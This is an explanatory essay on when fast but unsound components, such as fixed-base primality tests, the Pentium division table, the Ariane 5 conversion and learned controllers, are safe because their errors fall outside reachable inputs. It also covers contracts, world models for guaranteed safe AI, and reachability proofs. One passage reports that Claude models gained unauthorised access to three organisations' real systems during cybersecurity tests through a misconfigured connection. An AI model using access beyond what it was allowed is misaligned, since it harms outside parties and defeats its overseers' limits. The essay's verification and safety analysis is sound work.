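# Whether unsound but fast components can be safe when their errors never arise on reachable inputs

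## What does it mean for an unsound component to be safe where it is used?

Engineers sometimes knowingly use components that give wrong answers on certain inputs. They may replace a table of exact values with a neural network, or a slow proof with a quick arithmetic check. The usual defence is that the rest of the system never gives the component an input on which it fails. Programmers have relied on this defence in number-theory code and chip designers in division circuits, and it also comes up when engineers want to use neural networks on aircraft. The support for it may be a theorem, a comment in the source code, or an unwritten assumption.

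Speed is one reason to put up with such a part. To find out whether a number is prime, a program can try every possible divisor up to its square root, the method that cp-algorithms' *Primality tests* gives first. This is exact, but for a number near 2³² it can take some 65,000 divisions. The unsound test described below needs fewer than 200 multiplications, each with one division to take a remainder. (The gain depends on the job. Kun (2026), in *Problem*, reports that a test of this kind gets through all 32-bit numbers in about two minutes on a laptop, while an exact sieve produces the full list of 32-bit primes in 60 milliseconds.)

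Unsound components can also save memory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, take over 2 GB, while the neural networks that approximate them take about 3 MB. For some tasks, no exact method exists. Nobody knows how to write down, pixel by pixel, which photographs show a runway, so the only alternative to a learned component that sometimes errs is to have no component.

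### The premise as a statement about two sets

A *specification* states which outputs are acceptable for each input. A component is *unsound* if it breaks its specification on at least one input it could receive. All the inputs on which it does so form its *error set*, E. The *reachable set*, R, holds all the inputs that the component can receive in the system and surroundings in which it runs. The *reachability premise* is the claim that the two sets have no input in common:

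E ∩ R = ∅

The premise can hold whatever the size of E, even if E is infinite. E depends on the component and its specification, while R depends on everything around the component, including the code that calls it, the sensors, the weather, and the users. An engineer can therefore make the premise false without changing the component, and tests of the component alone will not detect this.

The definition needs a specification that covers every input, and learned components often lack one. Clavière and colleagues point out that the expected behaviour of a neural network is usually given by a set of example data, which defines the right answer only for those examples. For other inputs, E is undefined, not just unknown. Primality is specified for every whole number above 1, so it is a good example for showing exactly how the premise works.

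### A worked case: testing for primes with fixed bases

The strong probable-prime test, better known as the Miller–Rabin test, takes an odd number n and a second number a, called the base. PrimePages' *strong probable prime* defines the procedure. The test writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, with d odd, and computes the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes. Otherwise, the test squares the remainder and reduces it modulo n, repeating this up to s − 1 times. n passes if any of these results is n − 1 and fails otherwise.

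Every prime that does not divide the base passes the test. For such a prime n, Fermat's little theorem says that aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose square is 1 are 1 and n − 1. So taking square roots backwards from aⁿ⁻¹ either reaches n − 1 or gives 1 at every step down to aᵈ. A number that fails must therefore be composite. The test can err only by passing a composite number, which is then called a *strong pseudoprime* to that base.

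The smallest one for base 2 is 2047, which is 23 × 89, and the check is short enough to do by hand:

- 2047 − 1 = 2046 = 2 × 1023, so s = 1 and d = 1023.
- 2¹¹ = 2048, which is 2047 + 1, so 2¹¹ leaves remainder 1.
- 1023 = 11 × 93, so 2¹⁰²³ = (2¹¹)⁹³ leaves remainder 1⁹³ = 1.

So 2047 passes, and a program that uses only base 2 and treats every pass as a prime will return "prime" for it. Testing base 7 shows that 2047 is composite, because 7¹⁰²³ leaves remainder 942 when divided by 2047, not 1 or 2046.

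This suggests testing n with several bases and accepting it only if it passes them all. The combined test errs only on composites that pass for every base, and these are much rarer. Below 20,000, PrimePages lists six strong pseudoprimes for base 2, eight for base 7 and eleven for base 61, and no number is on more than one list. The smallest strong pseudoprime to all three bases is 4,759,123,141 (48,781 × 97,561). Gerhard Jaeschke published that bound in 1993, and *Strong pseudoprimes to base 61* in OEIS, the standard online catalogue of integer sequences, credits it to him.

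The largest unsigned 32-bit integer is 4,294,967,295. If the program can only ever pass unsigned 32-bit integers to the test, R stops about 464 million short of the first member of E. The premise holds, and bases 2, 7 and 61 give the right answer for every 32-bit input. (The code must let the primes 7 and 61 skip themselves as bases, and it must deal with 1 and the even numbers separately.)

Finding a composite number that passes the test does not prove that no smaller one does. Cook (2019), in *Testing for primes less than a quintillion*, notes that a few lines of code confirm that a particular 19-digit composite passes for the first nine prime bases, but that it took a proof by Jiang and Deng to show it is the smallest. These proofs are largely exhaustive searches, made feasible by theory. Sorenson and Webster (2015), in *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases*, build candidates out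 of their prime factors instead of testing every integer in turn. For each base, they use the smallest positive exponent that makes the base's power leave remainder 1 modulo each prime factor. By a known theorem, a composite can pass only if the factor 2 divides this exponent equally often for all its prime factors. (For 2047 and base 2, the exponent is 11 both modulo 23 and modulo 89.) Most combinations of primes fail this condition, so the search can discard them.

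| Bases | Smallest composite that passes all of them | Right for every signed 32-bit integer? | Right for every unsigned 32-bit integer? | Right for every unsigned 64-bit integer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,047 | no | no | no |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3,215,031,751 | yes | no | no |
| 2, 7, 61 | 4,759,123,141 | yes | yes | no |
| first nine primes | 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 | yes | yes | no |
| first twelve primes | 318,665,857,834,031,151,167,461 | yes | yes | yes |

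Suppose a programmer widens the input type from 32 to 64 bits but keeps the same three bases. The program still compiles and passes every old test. But R now runs up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and contains 4,759,123,141 and many larger strong pseudoprimes, so the component has become unsafe even though its error set hasn't changed.

The arithmetic may also overflow. Kun's code uses the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, and its comments say that the multiplications do not overflow because the inputs have 32 bits. That is a second reachability premise, about a different kind of error. The code enforces neither premise, since the function accepts any signed 64-bit integer. Both premises hold for signed 32-bit integers, which stop at 2,147,483,647, but both can fail for unsigned ones, which go up to about twice that. The unsigned range includes 3,215,031,751, the only composite number below 118 billion that passes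 the test for all four bases, and inputs above roughly 3.04 billion, for which the square of a remainder can exceed what a signed 64-bit variable holds. Kun and cp-algorithms both state that these four bases suffice for 32-bit integers, which is true if the integers are signed but has that one exception if they are unsigned.

Testing 64-bit numbers requires more bases and wider multiplication. cp-algorithms uses a set of seven bases for this range. The source code of Octave (2022), an open-source system for numerical computing, mentions the same seven but uses the first twelve primes instead, because its developers found no peer-reviewed article supporting the smaller set. They accepted five extra rounds per number to get better evidence about where the errors begin.

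Octave's code also relies on a reachability premise. According to a comment in the code, the internal function could loop forever on inputs of 37 or less. The developers tried checking for such inputs but left the check out because it slowed the function by over 20% in some cases, and the public function that calls this one never passes it such numbers. In the documentation, they ask users not to call the internal function directly. Cook's version of the test, by contrast, first asserts that the input lies below the proven bound, so a call with an input outside the safe range stops with an error message instead of returning a wrong answer.

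### Unreachable, harmless and rare errors

When people say that a component's errors "don't matter in practice", they may mean any of three things, and each supports a different conclusion.

They may mean that the errors are *unreachable*, which is the premise E ∩ R = ∅. In that case every output the system gets is acceptable, and any argument about the system that relies only on the component's specification holds as if the component were exact. It makes no difference how often the component runs or which reachable inputs are most common. A program can call the three-base test on 32-bit inputs a trillion times without getting a wrong answer. Even an opponent who picks the inputs cannot cause an error if they have to pick from R.

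They may mean that the errors are reachable but *harmless*. Suppose a collision-avoidance network advises a weak left turn where its specification requires a strong one. This error causes no collision if the two aircraft still stay at least 500 feet apart (the limit that Clavière and colleagues use for a collision) on every possible path. An engineer who can show this may use the network in that system, as far as collisions are concerned. The result does not carry over to a faster aircraft, where the weak turn may come too late, or to a different harm, such as needless turns in crowded airspace. It also requires an argument about the whole system, because the network's output doesn't show which errors are harmless.

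Or they may mean that the errors are reachable but *rare*. This is a claim about probability, so it needs to specify what the probability is over. In the randomised primality test, it is over the bases the program draws. At most a quarter of the possible bases let any given composite number through, so a program that draws 20 bases at random accepts that number with a probability below one in a trillion. This bound holds for every input. With most components, including the fixed-base test, the probability is over the inputs instead, so an error rate of "one input in a billion" applies only to a particular mix of inputs. Judging the risk also requires knowing how many times the system will run.

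Intel's Pentium division bug shows how a claim that errors never arise can weaken into a claim that they are rare. The processor looked up quotient digits in a table, and its designers left some entries empty because they believed no division would reach them. Ken Shirriff examined the silicon under a microscope, and his *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) attributes 16 missing entries to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. He found that 11 of them have no effect and five give wrong results. The remaining claim was that errors were rare, at about one in 9 billion values. Ordinary testing was poorly suited to finding the mistake, because testers trying to exercise every reachable entry will not write tests for an entry that everyone believes unreachable. Intel eventually fixed the bug by putting the value 2 into all the unused entries, according to Tom's Hardware's *30 year old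 Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. After that, correct division no longer depended on anyone having correctly identified which entries were reachable.

### Unsound components and unsound verifiers

The word "unsound" also applies to the tools that check components, where it means something worse. A *sound verifier* never declares an unsafe system safe. Clavière and colleagues contrast soundness with *completeness*, which means that a tool reports a fault only where one exists. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. They compute with a set somewhat larger than the true one, so they sometimes raise false alarms, but their "safe" verdicts are reliable.

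An unsound component is safe in a system that a sound verifier has passed, to the extent that the verifier's model of the system is accurate. If the verifier is unsound, its "safe" verdict is not a proof for any component. Clavière and colleagues call an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu "not totally sound" because it computed the reachable states only at separate instants. In their own example, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, so head-on they close by 1,300 feet each second. The collision zone is a circle 1,000 feet across, so a tool that checked once per second could find the intruder outside one side of the circle, then outside the other, and miss the collision in between.

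### Single outputs and whole runs

An *open-loop property* concerns a single input and its output, such as "if the intruder is close and to the left, the network does not advise a left turn". A *closed-loop property* concerns the whole system over time, where each output affects later inputs, such as "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other". The difference hardly matters for the primality test, since the answer for one number usually has no influence on which number comes next. It matters a great deal for a controller, because one bad turn may do no damage if the command a second later corrects it, and a run of commands that each look reasonable can still end in a collision. This is why Clavière and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can fully specify the network by itself, define failure for the whole system, with collisions as the "erroneous" states in their model regardless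 of what the network advised beforehand.

The loop also complicates the premise, because R now depends on the component. If a network turns the aircraft a little later than the table it replaces, the aircraft will reach positions it never would have reached under the table, and those positions become the network's next inputs. A record of every input the table received in service would therefore not give the network's reachable set.

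A full specification makes it possible to show that the component never errs without first finding R, which would require knowing the component's behaviour. One can instead use the set of all inputs that could arise if every earlier output were acceptable, allowing for every acceptable output the component could produce. If this set contains no member of E, the component never errs. All outputs before a first error would be acceptable, so the input that caused the error would belong to both this set and E, which is impossible if they share no members.

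## How are the inputs a system can meet written down?

A controller has too many reachable inputs to list one by one, so engineers describe the component's surroundings and work out the possible inputs from that description. For the three-base primality test, it is enough to say that the input is an unsigned 32-bit integer, but a component that steers something needs a longer description.

Imagine a delivery cart that rolls towards a wall. Once a second, a learned component receives a distance reading of r metres and sets the speed for the next second. Its specification allows any speed up to (r − 3)/2 metres per second and demands a stop if r is 3 or less. The component breaks this specification on readings below 1 metre and nowhere else. To find out whether it will ever receive such a reading, an engineer has to write down:

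- the starting states: the cart sets off from 20 to 30 metres away
- the law of motion: the cart only moves forwards, and at a speed of v it covers v metres in a second
- a bound on disturbances: on a wet floor it may travel up to 10% further than that
- a bound on sensor error: the reading is within half a metre of the true distance
- the other agents: nobody steps between the cart and the wall
- the time horizon: all of this holds until the sensor's next calibration

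The cart moves only when the reading exceeds 3 metres, so its true distance d must exceed 2.5. The reading is at most d + 0.5, which limits the speed to (d − 2.5)/2. Even with 10% of extra travel, each move covers at most 55% of the remaining distance to the 2.5-metre mark, so the cart never passes it. No reading can therefore fall below 2 metres, so the component is safe in this cart even though it fails below 1 metre.

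The calculation allows for every acceptable speed. Its result, the range from 2 to 30.5 metres, is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. Engineers prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because an omitted state may be an input on which the component fails.

Small changes to the description can overturn the result. With a sensor error of up to e metres, the same arithmetic gives a lowest reading of 3 − 2e. If the sensor starts out perfect and drifts by a quarter of a metre a month, e reaches 1 metre after four months, and from then on the component can receive readings on which it fails. A person who steps in front of the cart can make the premise false at once. Engineers cannot predict what people will do, but they can sometimes bound it, for instance by assuming that people walk in any direction at up to 2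 metres per second. A looser bound is more likely to be true, but it is harder to prove anything from it.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a promise about a component's outputs that applies only when its inputs meet a stated assumption. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets. For the primality test, the assumption is that the input is below 4,759,123,141, and the guarantee is a correct answer.

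A rule connects the contract to the rest of the system. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the simplest version. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever the part M belongs to a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. Let M₁ be the component, M₂ everything around it, and M₁ ∥ M₂ the two running together:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
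3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

If the component works correctly whenever A holds, and its surroundings make A hold on their own, then the whole system works correctly. In terms of sets, let A be the inputs that the assumption permits. Line 1 then requires A ∩ E = ∅ and line 2 requires R ⊆ A, which together imply the reachability premise, E ∩ R = ∅.

The component's makers can establish line 1 without knowing which system will use it, and the system's builders can check line 2 without knowing how the component works or exactly where it fails.

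*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves, for communicating programs, that the rule never passes an unsafe system. If lines 1 and 2 hold, A permits M₂'s part of any run of the combined system. A run that misbehaved would therefore mean that M₁ could misbehave under A, which line 1 rules out. The paper also proves that a suitable A exists for every safe system, since M₂ itself can always serve as A. This is little practical help, because the assumption is then as complicated as the surroundings. The hard part is finding an assumption short enough to check. For image-based controllers, researchers have had computers generate it.

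The rule does not allow circular reasoning, so line 2 fails for the cart. The surroundings keep the readings above 1 metre only if the component works correctly, and a faulty component could drive the cart into the wall. The calculation above avoids the circularity because it assumes only that all earlier speeds were acceptable.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines contracts so that a component complies however it behaves when the assumption A does not hold. A component can therefore meet its contract and still damage the system around it. The same paper requires a replacement contract to assume no more than the original and guarantee at least as much. So the twelve-base primality test can replace the three-base test in any program, but the three-base test cannot always replace the twelve-base test.

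### What keeps a premise true

Premises about a system's inputs can look alike on paper but differ greatly in how easily they fail. The most reliable rest on arithmetic or on a data type. A signed 16-bit variable cannot hold the number 40,000, so a premise that its value stays below 40,000 fails only if somebody edits the code. Premises that rest on physics need no maintenance either, but they hold only for the object the engineer had in mind. A limit on how fast one vehicle can accelerate, for example, may not apply to its successor.

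Other premises depend on configuration, such as a firewall rule or a switch on a circuit board. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The test prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A setting can be wrong from the first day without anyone noticing, so someone has to test the setting as well as the component that depends on it.

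Some premises hold only if staff follow an operating procedure. The cart's sensor stays within its error bound if somebody calibrates it on time, and staff may miss a calibration in a busy month. The weakest premises depend on how users and bystanders behave. Octave's developers can ask users not to call an internal function, but they cannot stop them. People may also change their behavior in response to the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. A record of a million safe miles from before that change would no longer describe the traffic the vehicles meet.

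It isn't always obvious which kind of premise one has. The Ariane engineers relied on a premise that seemed to be a fact about physics but was actually a fact about a particular rocket.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the conversion of one number.

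The rocket measured its attitude and movements with an inertial reference system, which the project had taken over from Ariane 4 with practically the same software. The system had two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Part of the software computed a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The software then converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. A larger value causes an error. Programmers can protect a conversion against this with extra instructions, but those take processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer.

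So the engineers analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They knowingly used a fast, unsound conversion whose error set was every value too large for 16 bits, and they assumed that the rocket's flight would never produce one.

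This was true on Ariane 4, whose path during the first 40 seconds of flight kept the variable below the limit with an adequate margin. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood which values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion was unchanged, but the reachable inputs now included some on which it failed.

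The error occurred first in the standby unit, which shut down 36.7 seconds after the ignition sequence began. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow. The boosters tore away from the main stage, which set off the self-destruct system.

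The value that caused the failure had no use in flight, because the software that computed it aligns the inertial system before launch and gives meaningful results only until lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this software kept running for a while so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the software would be the same as on the earlier rockets.

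A wrong horizontal bias would therefore have been harmless if the software had kept running. The board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The specification required a shutdown after any error because its writers had random hardware faults in mind. A healthy second unit can take over after such a fault, but a second unit with the same software and the same inputs fails in the same way after a software error.

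Tests could have caught the problem. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against conditions such as heat and vibration, but never with the countdown and trajectory of Ariane 5, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The full-flight simulations used software models in place of the two units. The project had earlier planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they were already considered fully qualified. The board accepted the project's reasons as technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in treating separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, as proof that the equipment would work on Ariane 5. When engineers later ran the software with the flight's actual trajectory, the failure occurred again.

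### What a record must contain for reuse

Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect in the Ariane 5 code. But the board found no justification for the decision in the source code, where protected and unprotected conversions appeared side by side. The volume of documents also hid the assumption behind this decision from outside reviewers.

The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", a statement of the operating restrictions that follow from how its makers built it. It told the project to identify all implicit assumptions about the values of quantities, in the code and in its justification documents, and to check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also asked for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and for justification documents to get the same attention as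 the code and stay consistent with it.

Suppose the record had contained the note "the horizontal bias cannot overflow". Nobody could have rechecked that for a new rocket, because it gives neither the limit nor the reason. A usable note would have been longer:

> This conversion fails above 32,767, and if it fails, both units shut down. On Ariane 4, given the attached trajectory, the value stays below that limit while this function runs. This needs to be rechecked for any other trajectory or running time.

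With such a note, engineers can check reuse by computing the values that the new trajectory produces and seeing whether they all satisfy the old assumption. The reader can judge from the note's last sentence how much effort the check deserves.

An assertion in the code, like the one in Cook's primality test, also records a limit. It would have been a poor choice here because it takes processor time, which the engineers were trying to save, and stops the program when the premise fails. A rocket's inertial system must not stop, because the unit could not recover its attitude after a restart.

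### How standards express premises

Standards for aircraft and road vehicles require developers to write some of these premises down. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a category called *deactivated code*, which serves some requirement but which the designers do not intend to run in a given installation. Examples are an unused library function or an option for another aircraft. The developer has to show, by analysis and testing, that this code cannot run by accident, and has to test it in any approved configuration where it does run. This is a reachability premise about code instead of data. The alignment software on Ariane 5 was similar in that it had no purpose after lift-off, but nobody had deactivated it. The inquiry board's first recommendation was to switch it off at that point.

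For vehicles and learned components, the premise usually takes the form of an *operational design domain*, a written description of the conditions the system was designed for. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated driving, provides a common scheme for writing one. It groups the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic).

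Such a description is easy for a person to read, but it does not yet define a set of inputs. "No heavy rain" does not specify which camera images the component will receive in light rain. To address part of this gap, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants in its 2024 guidance on machine learning to define a separate design domain for the learned component and to trace that domain's parameters to the conditions in which the whole system operates. This comes close to requiring R ⊆ A in writing. Drafts of AS6983/ED-324, a joint standard for machine learning in aviation from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, take a similar approach.

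The makers also have to decide what the system should do outside the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should meet its full specification in stated scenarios and a smaller core specification everywhere else. A backup system would keep the car within the core specification, and monitors would check during the drive whether the domain's assumptions still hold.

### A written model of the world for advanced AI

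That car is one example in a larger proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. They want to require a proof, or at least a numerical bound on the risk, before an AI system is used in a critical role. Such a guarantee needs a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model has the same role as the description of the cart and its wall. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a proof can only connect inputs to outputs, whereas people usually care about outcomes.

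The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate these effects. Its size depends on the task. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, it consists only of constraints on the programs' inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. An agent that diagnoses diseases, one of the paper's examples, would need an enormous model because it would have to cover the human body.

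Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions stay hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 2, a learning system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A single system may mix levels, with strict models of its own hardware and looser ones of society.

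People are the hardest part to model. The authors doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set. A model that allows a pedestrian to walk in any direction takes the same approach.

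Critics doubt that anyone can make such models accurate enough for the dangers that motivate the proposal. They argue that, in practice, engineers prove things about programs and only estimate what happens in the physical world. Before the 2021 Mars landing, the Perseverance rover team exhaustively checked a design for the landing computer, but the check did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, the critics say, one might have to simulate a virus in a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation would also need a starting state, and nobody can measure a whole body in that detail. Even with a valid proof, a buyer still has to establish that the machine they received is configured as the proof assumes.

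Advocates answer that a model must be true but need not be precise. To rule out that a virus infects people, they suggest checking whether any of its proteins might let it enter a human cell, and rejecting the sequence if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The check answers the demand for whole-body simulation, but it covers only the route to harm that somebody thought to write down, and a sequence might do damage in other ways.

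Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof based on it holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but about 37% for a million. The value of ε is itself a claim about the world that someone has to justify.

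They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't seem to follow, because a plan can succeed if the planner foresees one course of events well enough, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. A model that exists only inside the AI system is also of little use to a human auditor.

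Advocates' most general reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Ariane 501 is good evidence for writing assumptions down. But an explicit assumption can still be false, or so broad that nothing useful follows from it, and some critics think every honest over-approximation of human psychology would be too broad in this way. Advocates concede that chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open a domain, and suggest power grids and supply chains as better ones. Critics then object that advocates point to general-purpose AI to argue that the work is urgent, but to closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible.

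Advocates expect AI systems to do much of the work of writing the models, with human experts as auditors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists language models that write world models as programs among the options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested world models written by language models. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The language models tended to add structure that was not there when modelling games, while most left out structure that should have been there when modelling open-ended situations. Omission is the more dangerous fault because it makes the computed reachable set too small. These were unrevised drafts, and a mismatch with the reference does not always matter for safety, but the result counts against any plan that relies on automatic checks to catch bad models.

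*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety does not follow from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Accuracy is also an average over cases, so a high score does not rule out an error on a reachable input, and a single such error would make the reachability premise false.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funded Dalrymple's own attempt, had planned to pay for a general-purpose workflow for building such systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part of the programme as cancelled. ARIA (2025) describes a move from a narrow focus on controlling physical systems to a mathematical toolkit that also serves software and hardware verification. The programme will first apply this toolkit to cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance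 of AI, not to any failure of world models, so the decision does not prove the critics right. But it moves the work towards software, where a data type or a precondition can often state exactly which inputs may arrive.

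## How can it be proved that no reachable input triggers an error?

Once engineers have described a component's surroundings with equations and bounds, they can use a program to try to prove that no reachable input triggers an error. The program can calculate forward from the starting states to check whether any lead to an error, or backward from the errors to check whether any starting state leads to them. It can also search for a set of states that contains all the starting states and no errors, and that the system never leaves.

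These methods are easiest to follow on a system whose state is a single number x, such as a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. A learned controller has to keep x near zero. At each step it applies a correction of −0.5x, while a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, pushes the vehicle to one side. The next state is therefore

x − 0.5x + w

The vehicle starts with |x| ≤ 1. The correction is right when |x| ≤ 2 and wrong otherwise, so the error set is every x with |x| > 2.

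### Forward reachability

*Forward reachability* computes every state that is possible after one step, then every state that is possible after two, and so on. In the example, each step halves the distance from the middle and then adds at most the largest disturbance. If |w| can be as large as 1.2, the worst case runs:

- at the start: 1
- after one step: 0.5 × 1 + 1.2 = 1.7
- after two steps: 0.5 × 1.7 + 1.2 = 2.05

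The last value lies in the error set, so the premise is false. The failure happens when the vehicle starts at 1 and two full-strength gusts push it in the same direction.

If |w| is at most 1, the worst case runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2 without passing it. Checking a finite number of steps can't prove that it never passes 2. If the limit on |w| were 1.01, the vehicle would be safe for five steps but could enter the error set on the sixth. A proof covering five steps would be correct, but it wouldn't show that a longer drive is safe.

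### Inductive invariants

An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step of the system leaves, so every reachable state lies in it. If |w| ≤ 1, the interval from −2 to 2 is such a set. It contains the start, and from any x inside it, the next state is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 from the middle. The controller errs only outside this interval, so it never errs, however long the vehicle drives.

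As with the delivery cart, the argument is not circular, because the calculation uses the controller's output only at states inside the interval, where that output is correct.

Forward reachability sometimes finds an invariant by itself. If |w| ≤ 0.2, every state after one step lies within 0.7 of the middle, which is inside the starting interval. The starting interval is therefore an invariant, and the calculation can stop. If |w| ≤ 1, the computed sets keep growing and the calculation never reaches an invariant. A less precise calculation does reach one. If the program rounds each distance up to the next multiple of 0.5, it gets 1, 1.5, 2 and 2 again, so the sets stop growing.

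For systems with several variables, engineers often describe the invariant with a function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check a *barrier function* h, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. If a system moves continuously and starts in the safe set, it stays there as long as h never falls faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. Close to the boundary, h is nearly zero, so it can hardly fall and the state cannot cross. Finding a good barrier function is much harder than checking a proposed one with a program.

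### Backward reachability

*Backward reachability* starts from the error set and finds the states that could lead there. Suppose again that |w| can be 1.2. A state can lead to an error in one step if 0.5|x| + 1.2 > 2, which means |x| > 1.6. Likewise, a state can get past 1.6 in one step if |x| > 0.8. Some starting states lie between 0.8 and 1, so the vehicle can reach an error in two steps, as the forward calculation showed.

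If |w| ≤ 1, the only states that can lead to an error in one step are those with |x| > 2, which are already errors. The backward set therefore does not grow, and the proof is complete after one step, whereas the exact forward calculation would never terminate.

When a system is subject to disturbances, "leads to" is ambiguous. From x = 1.7, a strong gust takes the vehicle into the error set, but in calm weather the vehicle returns towards the middle. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore distinguish states that *may* reach a target from states that *must* reach it. To prove that a system avoids errors, a tool needs every state that may reach them, and including a few extra states causes a false alarm at worst. To prove that a system reaches a goal, such as a parking space, the tool can count only the states that must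 reach it. Including even one extra state would make that proof wrong, so if the tool's set is inexact, it has to be too small rather than too large.

Researchers have worked much less on the backward direction, partly because neural networks are hard to run in reverse. A network computes one output from each input, but many scattered inputs can produce the same output. FABRIC, the method that Akinwande and colleagues propose, starts with the whole region in which the system is meant to operate and computes a loose set of possible predecessors. It then repeats the calculation inside that set, which allows tighter bounds. For a simplified car, the result was over 40 times smaller than an earlier tool's and took less time. For a rotating aircraft with six state variables, it was over 2,900 times smaller. (Researchers have also used backward reachability on aircraft collision avoidance, after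 rounding the network's inputs to a finite set of values.)

FABRIC combines the two directions. It calculates forward for most of the run and backward for the rest, then checks whether the two sets overlap. In the example with |w| up to 1.2, one step forward reaches 1.7, and one step back gives every state beyond 1.6. The sets overlap, so one step in each direction is enough to reveal the two-step failure. When the sets are over-approximations, an overlap does not prove that an error is reachable, but if they do not overlap and no earlier forward set contains an error, the system is safe for the whole run.

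Combining forward and backward analysis saves time only on some problems. For the car, Akinwande and colleagues split 50 steps into 47 forward and 3 backward. FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster than forward analysis at proving a single property. But one forward analysis can check both whether the car reaches its goal and whether it avoids danger, while FABRIC needs a separate analysis for each. With both analyses counted, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster. It was slower on an easy cart problem with 20 steps, and took up to twice as long on the aircraft problem with 10.

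### Bounding the output of a network

The formula −0.5x is much simpler than a real controller, which computes its output with many artificial neurons. The most common kind, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which one can write as max(0, z). Suppose the example controller uses two of them:

−0.5 × max(0, x) + 0.5 × max(0, −x)

This equals −0.5x for every x. The network may have other neurons that output 0 when |x| ≤ 2 and cause the errors when |x| > 2.

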